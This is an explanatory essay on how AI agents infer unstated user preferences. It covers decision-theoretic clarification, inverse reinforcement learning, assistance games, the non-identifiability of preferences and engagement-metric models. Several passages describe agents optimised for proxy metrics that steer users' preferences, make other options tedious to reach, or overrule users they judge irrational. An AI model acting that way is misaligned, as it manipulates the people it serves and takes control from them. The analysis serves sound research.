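# AI Agents That Infer Unstated Preferences: Do They Represent Users or Reshape Them?

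## What an agent must guess when a request leaves things out

An AI agent is a program that can act on a person's behalf, such as by sending an email or buying a ticket, while a chatbot only answers. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and ordinary instructions are incomplete. For example, a user might type to a personal assistant, "I have a meeting in Chicago, book me a flight." The request includes a city and an action, but no price limit, cabin class, airline, departure time, or amount of slack to allow before the meeting. It also leaves open whether a connection is acceptable, whether to buy a return ticket, and whether the agent should pay at once or come back with a shortlist first. A request is underspecified when it leaves open choices the user would care about. An agent that carries out such a request has to settle all of those choices somehow, even if it only takes the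 top search result.

### The terms, applied to the Chicago request

The *instruction* is the wording of the request, such as "book a flight to Chicago." The *intention* is what the user has decided to bring about, in this case being in the room when a meeting starts. Following the instruction usually serves the intention. But if the organiser moved the meeting online this morning, buying the ticket would follow the instruction without serving the intention. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user asks for a business trip and specifies the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. Despite these details, the agent mistakes the trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the venue.

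A *stated preference* is a ranking of options that the user has expressed. If she had added "nothing before eight", that would be a stated preference. An *unstated preference* is a ranking that she holds, or would hold if asked, but has not expressed. For example, she might be willing to pay $100 more to avoid a connection. Unstated preferences may include ones she has been aware of for years, such as hating connections, and ones she has never thought about, such as which of Chicago's airports she would rather use.

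An *inferred preference* is the agent's estimate of what a user prefers, which may be wrong. The agent draws it from her words, her past behaviour or her *user profile*, the stored facts and inferences about her. A profile can mix what she told the software ("lives in Boston") with what the software concluded ("dislikes early starts", "is probably well off"). The inference that she is probably well off could lead an agent to offer her more expensive flights, whatever she had asked for.

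The last term is *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that a developer optimises in place of what the user values. The company that builds the assistant cannot observe whether the trip suited her, but it can count how often users accept the first flight offered or how many stars they give afterwards. An agent can raise its acceptance rate by finding flights that people like, or by making the other flights tedious to reach.

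### Three ways to fill a gap

The easiest way to fill a gap is with a default, a rule that the agent applies to everybody. For the Chicago request, it might be to book the cheapest nonstop economy flight that lands two hours before the meeting. A default requires no personal data or attention from the user, and she can predict it after a trip or two. It works less well for anyone who differs from the traveller the designer had in mind. Someone with a bad back gets the same seat as everyone else and may never notice that there was a choice.

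An agent can instead infer the answer from data about this particular user. The idea goes back to *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), in which Pattie Maes, then at MIT, proposed a personal software assistant that would learn its job from its user and from other users' agents. She described prototypes that scheduled meetings, handled email, filtered news and picked entertainment.

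*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), a forerunner of that article, describes a mail agent that watched its user and stored each situation together with the action she took, such as a message from a mailing list and the folder she saved it in. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for the closest stored situations, giving most weight to the features, such as the sender, that had best predicted her past actions. It then predicted an action and calculated its confidence in the prediction. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. If it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a log that she could inspect. The user set both thresholds for each kind of action, so she could require more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse.

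Maes and Kozierok also give two conditions under which this approach should work. The user's behaviour has to be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn, and it has to differ from other people's, or built-in knowledge may do better. These conditions are a fair guide to when inferring flight preferences is worthwhile. A consultant who flies twice a month leaves a usable record, but someone who flies once a year leaves too little to learn from, so her agent has to use a default or ask her.

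Even a long record shows what the user did but seldom why. Five late-night flights home might mean that she likes to save money, or that she wanted to be there when her children woke up. The right flight to Chicago depends on which explanation is true. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that current assistants tend to repeat or speed up existing habits, even where these run against the person's needs. Their example is a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to master the subject.

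Zhao and colleagues built a system that infers people's motives by connecting many small observations of their computer use. Across 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored much higher for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a separate trial with 12 participants, an agent that used these conclusions proposed actions that met people's underlying needs significantly better, with no loss of immediate usefulness. The trial is small, but it suggests that the reasons behind behaviour are worth pursuing. The drawbacks for users are considerable, because the system watched each participant's computer use for at least four days, and an explanation of someone's motives is harder for them to check than a note that they prefer aisle seats.

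The remaining option is for the agent to ask a clarifying question before it acts, but this takes the user's time and attention. Bansal and colleagues describe an email assistant that keeps asking about tone, length and recipients after the user has already made these clear, which removes much of the point of having an assistant. Questions may also fail to fill the gap because, as Zhao and colleagues note, people often struggle to put their needs into words even when asked.

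Many people nevertheless want an agent to check with them. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,442 Australian adults, half of whom would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. Respondents were most willing to hand over adding items to a shopping list, but only 25% agreed to that. Only 26% would consider a personal agent, so the figures may overstate how much checking people would want once they had one.

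When should an agent ask, then, and when should it just book? Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated this as a problem in decision theory. The agent estimates the probability *p* that the user has a certain goal, and each possible outcome gets a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is then

*p* × (value of acting if she has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if she does not).

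The agent works out the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, and takes whichever option comes out highest.

Suppose the agent has found a 7 a.m. nonstop flight for the Chicago trip. The ticket is non-refundable, and *p* is the probability that the user would choose this flight.

- Booking the right flight unasked is worth 1 and booking the wrong one 0. Asking is worth 0.9 if the flight is right, since it costs her a minute, and 0.8 if it is wrong, since she must then look at others. Booking beats asking only when *p* is above 0.89.
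- If the ticket is refundable, a wrong booking might be worth 0.6. The threshold drops to 0.67.
- If the ticket is non-refundable but she is in the middle of a presentation, asking might be worth only 0.6 or 0.5. The threshold drops to 0.56.

How sure an agent should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how busy the user is. Horvitz tested the approach in LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something, and then waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. Horvitz recommended that agents generally do less when they are uncertain, but do it correctly. A travel agent program, for example, could hold a fare for a day without paying for it.

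### Accuracy and influence

All of this concerns accuracy, meaning whether the guess matches something the user already wants. Influence is a separate question of whether acting on the guess changes what she wants. An agent can do well on either and badly on the other.

Suppose an agent booking a trip to Chicago infers from a traveler's complaint in an old email that she would like extra legroom when the surcharge is small. The inference is correct, and she would have confirmed it if asked. The agent buys the seat for that trip and for every other trip that year. By December she won't fly without extra legroom, so she pays surcharges she would have refused in January and no longer considers airlines that don't sell such seats. The agent guessed accurately, but she now wants something she would not have wanted if she had kept choosing seats herself.

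Suppose the agent wrongly guesses that she would accept a 6 a.m. departure to save $90. When she sees the confirmation, she pays a fee to move to a later flight. The mistake costs her money but does not change her preferences for her next trip.

The legroom habit may not be bad, since people pick up tastes from colleagues and hotels too. But influence makes these agents hard to evaluate because it can be mistaken for accuracy. If an evaluator asks the user in December whether the agent knows her seating preferences, she will say yes, but she would say the same if the original guess had been poor and she had merely got used to the result. To distinguish the two, the evaluator has to know what she wanted at the start, and preferably how her tastes would have developed without the agent.

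The early designs did not make this separation. In Horvitz's formula, the user either has the goal or lacks it before the agent acts, and there is no term for the action changing the goal. Maes and Kozierok expected habits to change, so their agent deleted its oldest examples to keep up. But it also stored each action the user approved as an example of her behaviour. If she approved a suggestion only because it was in front of her and looked good enough, the agent stored it alongside her unprompted choices and could become more confident as a result, although this hardly mattered for mail folders.

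What an agent guesses matters more when it controls a payment card. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up one such assistant, Meta's Muse, in its first six weeks, and that shopping was their most common use. Muse can also control a user's email and calendar, according to *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026).

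In *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, Rijo (2026) described a survey of 7,675 American adults from June 2026, before Muse appeared. Only 8% used agents, but 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. The firm behind the survey sells advice on how brands can show up in AI answers, so it has an interest in the 40% figure being high. Even 8% of American adults is many millions of people.

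### Four views of what an agent should do

The value-learning view is that the user's wants are facts the agent cannot see directly, so it should remain unsure of them while it learns from what she says and does. The proxy-metric view is that the problem lies in the objective, because an agent that its developer optimises for clicks or approval will misread users and then push them towards whatever scores well, however good it becomes at guessing. The construction view is that people often form a preference while deciding, so the agent should help the user work out what she wants from the Chicago trip rather than assume she already has a preference. The loyalty view is that what matters is whose interests the agent serves, and that it has a duty like that of a trustee or a lawyer, which it cannot fulfil just by matching the user's preferences closely.

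## The view that wants are hidden facts an agent can learn

On the value-learning view, the agent's job is to work out how the traveller bound for Chicago ranks the available flights. The techniques come from a narrower problem in machine learning, that of inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the software learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the procedure. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes that it is the best possible for some reward function, and searches for that function. A reward function is useful to a personal assistant because it carries over to new situations.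 If the user's usual airline drops a route, an agent that only copies her past bookings has nothing to copy, but one that knows how much she would pay to avoid a connection can choose among flights she has never seen.

Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives the example of a reward function that is zero everywhere. It fits any behaviour, because someone who is indifferent to everything has no reason to act differently. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured small rewards and reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. These are reasonable tie-breakers, but the designer chooses them rather than inferring them from the data.

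Later work changed inverse reinforcement learning in two ways that matter for assistants. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the single best guess with a probability for each candidate reward function, so that an agent can tell a strong inference from a weak one. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that people behave perfectly and modelled real drivers, whose route choices are noisy.

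### Why the agent should stay unsure

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, turned these methods into a general proposal for AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He argues that people can rarely state an objective completely and correctly, so a machine that treats the stated objective as final will pursue the wrong thing, and a more capable machine will pursue it more effectively.

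Russell argues that uncertainty about a user's preferences should change what an agent does when the agent can learn more about them. If the agent will never learn anything more, it can average over the possibilities and act as though the average were the user's real preference. This shortcut fails once further evidence is available, because the agent can then gain by waiting for the evidence or asking for it.

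Letting the user interrupt becomes worthwhile for the same reason. Suppose the agent is about to pay for a flight that is worth 10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because it might clash with a family birthday. Paying at once has an expected value of 1. If she can see the booking and cancel it, she cancels only when the flight is bad, and the expected value rises to 7. An agent that was certain the flight was good would see no benefit in letting her cancel. Russell cites a general result that a machine unsure of a person's preferences never expects to do worse by letting the person switch it off. Both my example and the basic result assume that the person knows when to intervene.

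The main strength of this view is that a designer does not need separate rules for asking questions, accepting corrections and leaving things alone. An agent that aims only to satisfy the user's wants, and treats those wants as uncertain, has a reason to do all three.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. They pointed out that plain inverse reinforcement learning has an awkward feature for a helper: a robot that adopts the preferences it observes over breakfast will want coffee for itself. What the user needs is a robot that wants her to have coffee. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, is a game for two players, a human H and a machine R, with these parts:

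- *S*, the possible states of the world, such as which flights are on sale and what is in the calendar.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the machine.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the two players take those actions.
- Θ, the possible descriptions of what the human wants. The human observes the true one, θ, and the machine does not.
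- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), a reward that depends on θ and goes to both players alike.
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the starting probabilities, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A best pair of strategies maximises the expected discounted total of *R*. Since the machine's score depends on θ, it has a reason to learn θ, although the definition does not require this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's probabilities over θ, so the machine does not have to keep the whole history.

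The human also has a reason to teach, which can mean doing something she would not do alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that she prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of both, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

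The same action therefore means different things from different people. If someone chooses one paperclip and one staple, the robot can conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is ignoring it, but only that θ is close to 0.5 if the person is teaching it. What the machine should conclude from one action depends on how it thinks the human would have acted under every other preference, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games. A traveller who knows that her assistant is learning may turn down a flight she finds barely acceptable so that the assistant won't offer it again. An assistant that takes the refusal at face value will overestimate her dislike of the flight.

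### A worked example: how a past booking changes the value of asking

To learn from choices, the agent needs a formula that connects wants to choices. Most of this literature uses the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice | θ) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

The person usually picks the option that is better for her but sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. The number β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes close to always picking the best option.

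Suppose an agent is choosing between a cheap flight to Chicago and a comfortable one. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being someone who cares about cost and 0.3 to the user being someone who cares about comfort. The two types value each flight differently.

| What the agent does | Value if she cares about cost | Value if she cares about comfort | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the cheap flight | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
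| Book the comfortable flight | 0 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Ask, get a truthful answer, then book | 10 | 12 | 10.6 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the cheap flight. Asking adds 10.6 − 7.6 = 3.0, so the agent should ask if interrupting her would subtract less than 3.0. The value of asking is calculated here from what the answer would change, whereas it was an input in the earlier calculation based on Horvitz's formula.

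Now the agent finds one earlier trip on which she had the same choice and took the cheap flight. Take β to be 0.2. If she cares about cost, the probability of that booking was e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. If she cares about comfort, it was e^0.4 ÷ (e^0.4 + e^2.4), or about 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales so that the two sum to 1:

0.7 × 0.88 ÷ (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 0.945.

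The agent is now fairly sure that she cares about cost. Asking her would help only in the 5.5% of cases where the agent is wrong, and it would gain her 10 in those cases, so asking is worth about 0.55. If an interruption is a loss of 1 to her, the agent now buys the cheap ticket without asking, even if it would have asked before it saw the old booking.

How much the agent learns from each booking depends heavily on β. Each cheap booking multiplies the odds that she cares about cost by e^(10β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.2. If β were 0.05, one booking would raise the probability from 0.7 only to 0.79, and asking would still be worth about 2.1. If β were 1, one booking would make it nearly certain that she cares about cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where a person taught a robot by demonstration. The robot did best when it assumed the person was moderately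 reliable. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, too many different preferences predicted the same path.

A worse problem arises if the model leaves something out. Suppose the user's employer paid for the earlier trip and allowed only the cheapest fare. Both types of user would then have made the same booking, so it is no evidence of which type she is. The probability should have stayed at 0.7, and the question is still worth 3.0. The agent's model omits the rule, so the agent overestimates how much it has learned. If she does care about comfort, she gets a flight worth 2 when one question would have got her a flight worth 12. More bookings under the rule make the error worse, because the agent counts each one as independent evidence of thrift.

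The agent could allow for such rules. If it had given even odds that one existed, the old booking would have raised the agent's probability from 0.7 to only about 0.80, and asking would still have had a value of about 2.0. But this protects the user only against constraints that someone thought to put in the model. The model would also have to include the possibility of a spouse who dislikes the expense, or a website that listed the comfortable flight on its third page.

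In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built the calculation into language-model agents. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The agent picks one, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates its probabilities and estimates how good its best action would then be. It repeats this, averages the results and subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time. It asks the question only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately.

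This differs from asking whichever question would reduce uncertainty most. Asking a traveller whether they prefer window or aisle could reveal a lot about their preferences, but the answer is useless if only middle seats are left. The method also covers cases where the user can correct a mistake afterwards, as with a refundable ticket. In those cases, by its calculation, there is often no benefit to asking first. With simulated users, the method did better than several rival approaches while asking fewer questions.

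### Whether the method works outside toy problems

For years assistance games were mostly theoretical, because finding the best strategy under uncertainty takes so much computation that examples had to be tiny. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exploits the fact that the human knows everything relevant, which reduces the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also works when the human is not fully rational.

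The largest test so far is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard learning algorithm placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers therefore separated prediction from action. A neural network predicts the goal and the player's next moves, and the system then searches ahead through possible actions, as chess programs do.

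The assistant dug out a foundation after watching a player mark its outline. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It significantly reduced the number of blocks human players had to place or break, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

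These are good results, and they remove the objection that assistance games cannot scale at all. They are less informative about whether an assistant can discover what people want, because each participant had a set house to build. A traveller who has not thought about which airport she prefers has no such fixed goal for an assistant to discover.

The study also provides evidence against the noisy-choice model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of predicting what players would do next. A reward-maximising model with some randomness, which approximates noisy choice, predicted real players far worse than models that copied recordings of people. It built 96% of a house in five minutes, while people built 42%. The best assistants came from a hybrid of imitation and planning. Minecraft players are slow for many reasons unrelated to their goals, so the noisy-choice model may suit flight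 bookings better, but its fit should not be assumed.

Timing also makes inference harder. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers that must infer a person's goal while the person is still working. It notes that a late guess helps little, while an early wrong guess can carry a large penalty because the helper works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course.

Assistants that must infer preferences also face computational limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who interact many times, where the assistant sees the person's actions but never her preferences. They gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. They also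 proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are different are in fact the same.

That is a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. But the guarantee is less useful for a personal assistant because it requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too. It also assumes that the assistant's actions do not change her preferences, although they may vary from day to day.

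### The objection that behaviour fits any preference

The employer's rule misled the agent because the agent lacked a fact about the world. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that there is a deeper problem, which more facts about behaviour cannot solve. People procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to sales tactics, so their choices don't reliably show what they want. To infer wants from behaviour, an agent must therefore infer both the person's reward function and the "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into action, but it observes only the combined result.

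The flight example shows the difficulty if β can be negative, meaning that the person tends to pick what is worse for her. A comfort-lover with β = −0.2 books the cheap flight with probability e^−0.4 ÷ (e^−0.4 + e^−2.4), or 0.88, the same as a cost-minder with β = 0.2. Because the two hypotheses make identical predictions about every future choice between these flights, the agent's odds between them will be the same after a thousand bookings as they were at the start. Yet the agent should buy the cheap ticket for the cost-minder and the comfortable one for the comfort-lover, even though she would rarely buy it for herself.

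For their general result, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any agent could know. They prove that every reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs exactly what the person does. It follows that whatever the agent does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

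This ambiguity is different from the one that Ng and Russell found. If the agent can assume that a person chooses optimally, it can watch her in many different environments and narrow down her reward function until only the scale of the numbers is unknown, which does not affect any choice. Without that assumption, watching her in new environments does not help the agent narrow it down.

The natural response is that the perverse comfort-lover is a far-fetched theory and that the agent should prefer simple explanations. Scientists choose between theories that fit the data equally well in this way all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the planner and the reward together. By that measure, some of the simplest accounts of a traveller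 are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and has a fixed habit of doing what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to do precisely what she does, and succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails every time.

Each of these needs a description of her behaviour and a line or two of extra code. A realistic account cannot be much shorter, because its planner, when run on its reward, must also reproduce her behaviour. It is probably much longer, because it must specify her biases in detail. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine.

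Negating both the reward and the planner in the realistic account gives another account, which describes the person as wanting the opposite of what she really wants and always acting against those wants. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the description is hardly longer. We therefore cannot distinguish a person's wants from their opposites by preferring simpler descriptions.

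In this argument, the mirror-image result and the low complexity of the absurd accounts are theorems, provided that the programming language is reasonable, meaning that short operations have short programs. The claim that the realistic account is much longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence of how much human judgements of rationality vary. The inference still fails if simplicity is measured differently, for instance by counting running time as well as length.

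In practice the danger is smaller than the theorem may suggest. If the agent starts out 99% sure that people choose in their own favour, it considers the cost-minder 231 times as likely as the perverse comfort-lover, the bookings don't change that ratio, and the agent books sensible flights. But the 99% came from a programmer, not from the bookings, and with a different number the agent would have read the same record differently and been just as consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as choosing well, which no observation can settle. They compare their result to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not entail what ought to be.

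### Four replies

**An agent can assume something about how people reason.** Armstrong and Mindermann themselves favour this reply. They observe that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, which requires shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An agent could use the same assumptions. For example, researchers have written particular biases into the planner, such as excessive weight on the present, and then inferred a person's preferences and bias together. An agent using this method would treat a traveller who keeps booking late and paying more as someone who procrastinates, rather than someone who prefers high fares.

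Nobody has shown which assumptions are correct. Predictive accuracy cannot settle this because the rival accounts predict the same behaviour, which limits what the Minecraft comparison can prove. The imitation models predicted players' behaviour better than the noisy-choice model did, but even a perfect prediction of a booking would not show whether the traveller was glad of it. Assuming irrationality is also risky, because an agent that believes the user chooses badly has a reason to overrule her. The argument for letting her cancel the flight relied on her cancelling for good reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine devoted to serving an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

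More kinds of evidence can help separate a user's wants from her employer's rule. Bookings she paid for herself would expose the rule at once. Evidence about how she reached a decision may go further. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could read the procedure in her head could tell which she wanted by seeing whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner. The nearest an assistant can get is a log of its user's searches. Sorting by price before choosing suggests thrift, while opening the company's travel policy first suggests a rule.

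Such evidence improves everyday guesses, but it does not refute the theorem, because someone still has to decide what the steps of the procedure mean. Variable labels in a computer program help if the observer trusts them, but a brain has no labels. Sorting by price is also behaviour, so it has to be interpreted too.

In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) infer users' goals from what they say. They criticise the noisy-choice model because people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of their own reasons. Their agent keeps a list of possible goals in plain English and asks a language model to play a person with each goal. If the user has said "I'd like something sweet", the agent checks how likely those words would be from someone who wants cocoa and from someone who wants noodles, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The language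 model also plays a person with no particular goal. When that person best fits what the user has said, the agent takes this as a sign that the right goal is missing from the list and proposes new ones.

The method is an advance for an assistant that might get any request, because a designer no longer has to list all the goals beforehand. The evidence that it finds people's goals better is weak. Ma and colleagues tested it on simulated users in grocery shopping and household tasks. Human raters saw no significant gain over a version that kept no list and read the whole conversation, although the method did beat a version that kept the list without the probabilities.

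Language has another weakness as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, which is that talking is also behavior. If asked which flight she wants, the perverse comfort-lover might say the cheap one. The value of 3.0 for asking a question assumed that the user knows what she wants and answers truthfully. That is usually a fair assumption, but it is still an assumption about the planner.

**One reply is to rely on models trained on human text.** Language models are trained on many sentences in which people explain each other's behavior, such as "she only took the early flight because her boss insisted". If humans share assumptions about wants and mistakes, these models may have picked them up, and nobody would have to write them down. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both depend on this when they let a language model propose goals and judge how well they fit. This is perhaps the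 most promising reply, because a model trained on novels and advice columns would hardly ever produce the absurd accounts of the traveller.

Learning wants from human judgements in text works only if those judgements are right, and trusting them is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A model trained on such inconsistent judgements could learn a blend that fits no particular user. Greater capability may not help. When Ma and colleagues tested the inference step alone on multiple-choice questions, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the right goal 94.4% of the time, while a model with 70 billion did so only 88.3% of the time.

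### How much there is to find

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a reasonable account of a person's wants exists and ask whether an agent could identify it. Some writers on value learning doubt that such an account exists. The dialogue *Humans aren't agents* suggests that people do want things, but that an observer can model them as wanting different things depending on their surroundings and on how detailed the model is. *The AI is the model* argues similarly that saying someone wants to go to the gym describes him at one level of abstraction, and that no single level is the correct one. A traveller may want the cheap flight when she looks at her bank balance and the comfortable one when she thinks about her bad back, with no further fact about which she wants overall.

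Uncertainty about the planner matters more for some jobs than for others. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as the attempt to learn what humans care about so well that a machine could pursue it more capably than they can. The uncertainty is most serious there, because the machine would act in situations where nobody could check its work against their own judgement. A flight assistant only has to rank a few dozen tickets for one person, who will see the result and can complain. A crude model with sensible assumptions may be good enough for that job, provided that her complaints still reflect what she wanted before the agent began choosing for her.

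## The view that optimising a metric misreads users and then changes them

On the proxy-metric view, a flight assistant may misread a user if a company trains it to raise metrics such as acceptances, time spent on a booking or return visits. Training then favours whatever "preference" best predicts the metric, whether or not the user holds it. The assistant may also change what she wants, because a user with different wants might raise the metric further.

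Misreading users and changing them call for different remedies. Better evidence about what users want would reduce misreading, but an assistant could know exactly what a user wants at every moment and still change what she wants.

### Misreading: when more use means less benefit

Suppose a user accepts flights more often when the offer includes the warning "only two seats left". She may like to decide quickly, or she may hate being hurried and accept because she is afraid of losing the seat. Acceptances rise either way, so an assistant trained on acceptances will show her more warnings and may add a taste for quick decisions to her profile.

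Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this problem mathematically for online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The host means well, and the platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. It arises because the platform can observe only what people do and takes that for what they want.

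In the model, a user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two parts of her compete to decide when she stops. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item. With probability *p*, the item tempts the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Each item gives the reflective self an average value of *v* until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For each item, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its "span".

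A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, she gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

expected use = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

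The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit is not negative.

Here is what happens when an item is worth 3 and her time is worth 1 (*v* = 3, *W* = 1):

| Content | Items per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.5) | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.5) | 5 | 1 |
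| Interesting for longer (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.8) | 5 | 10 |

A platform that measures session length would see a user go from two items to five whether it had made its content very moreish or more interesting, and would count both as the same success. But the moreish content cuts her benefit by three quarters, while the interesting content multiplies it by two and a half. If the platform keeps raising *p*, her use climbs until *p* reaches 0.8, when she looks at six items and gains nothing. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, and her use falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in people who use a platform heavily and then abruptly delete their accounts.

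Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that hooks people is often content they enjoy. Suppose the value of an item rises linearly with *p*, from 3 when *p* is 0 to 4 when *p* is 0.5. The user's benefit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at *p* = 0.5, where she looks at three items. After that, her benefit falls while her use keeps growing, and it reaches zero at about 9.5 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to the peak, and session lengths alone can't be used to find where the peak is.

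Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises use is worse for the user than some alternative, it is either more moreish than the content that is best for her, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. For a flight assistant, the longer span is probably the bigger danger, since few people feel compelled to keep booking flights. An assistant that spreads a booking over ten messages will look more engaging than one that finishes in two. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising use comes close to maximising benefit.

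A platform needs data other than session lengths to find out which situation it is in. In the example with *p* = 0.75, a session of three items leaves the user about 2.2 better off on average, and a session of ten leaves her about 1.5 worse off than if she had never started. With the interesting content, a session of ten items is worth 20 to her. A short survey after some sessions would reveal the difference, even if too few people answered to train a system on their responses. The platform could also check whether fewer people were visiting but staying longer, or suggest a break and see how many users left immediately.

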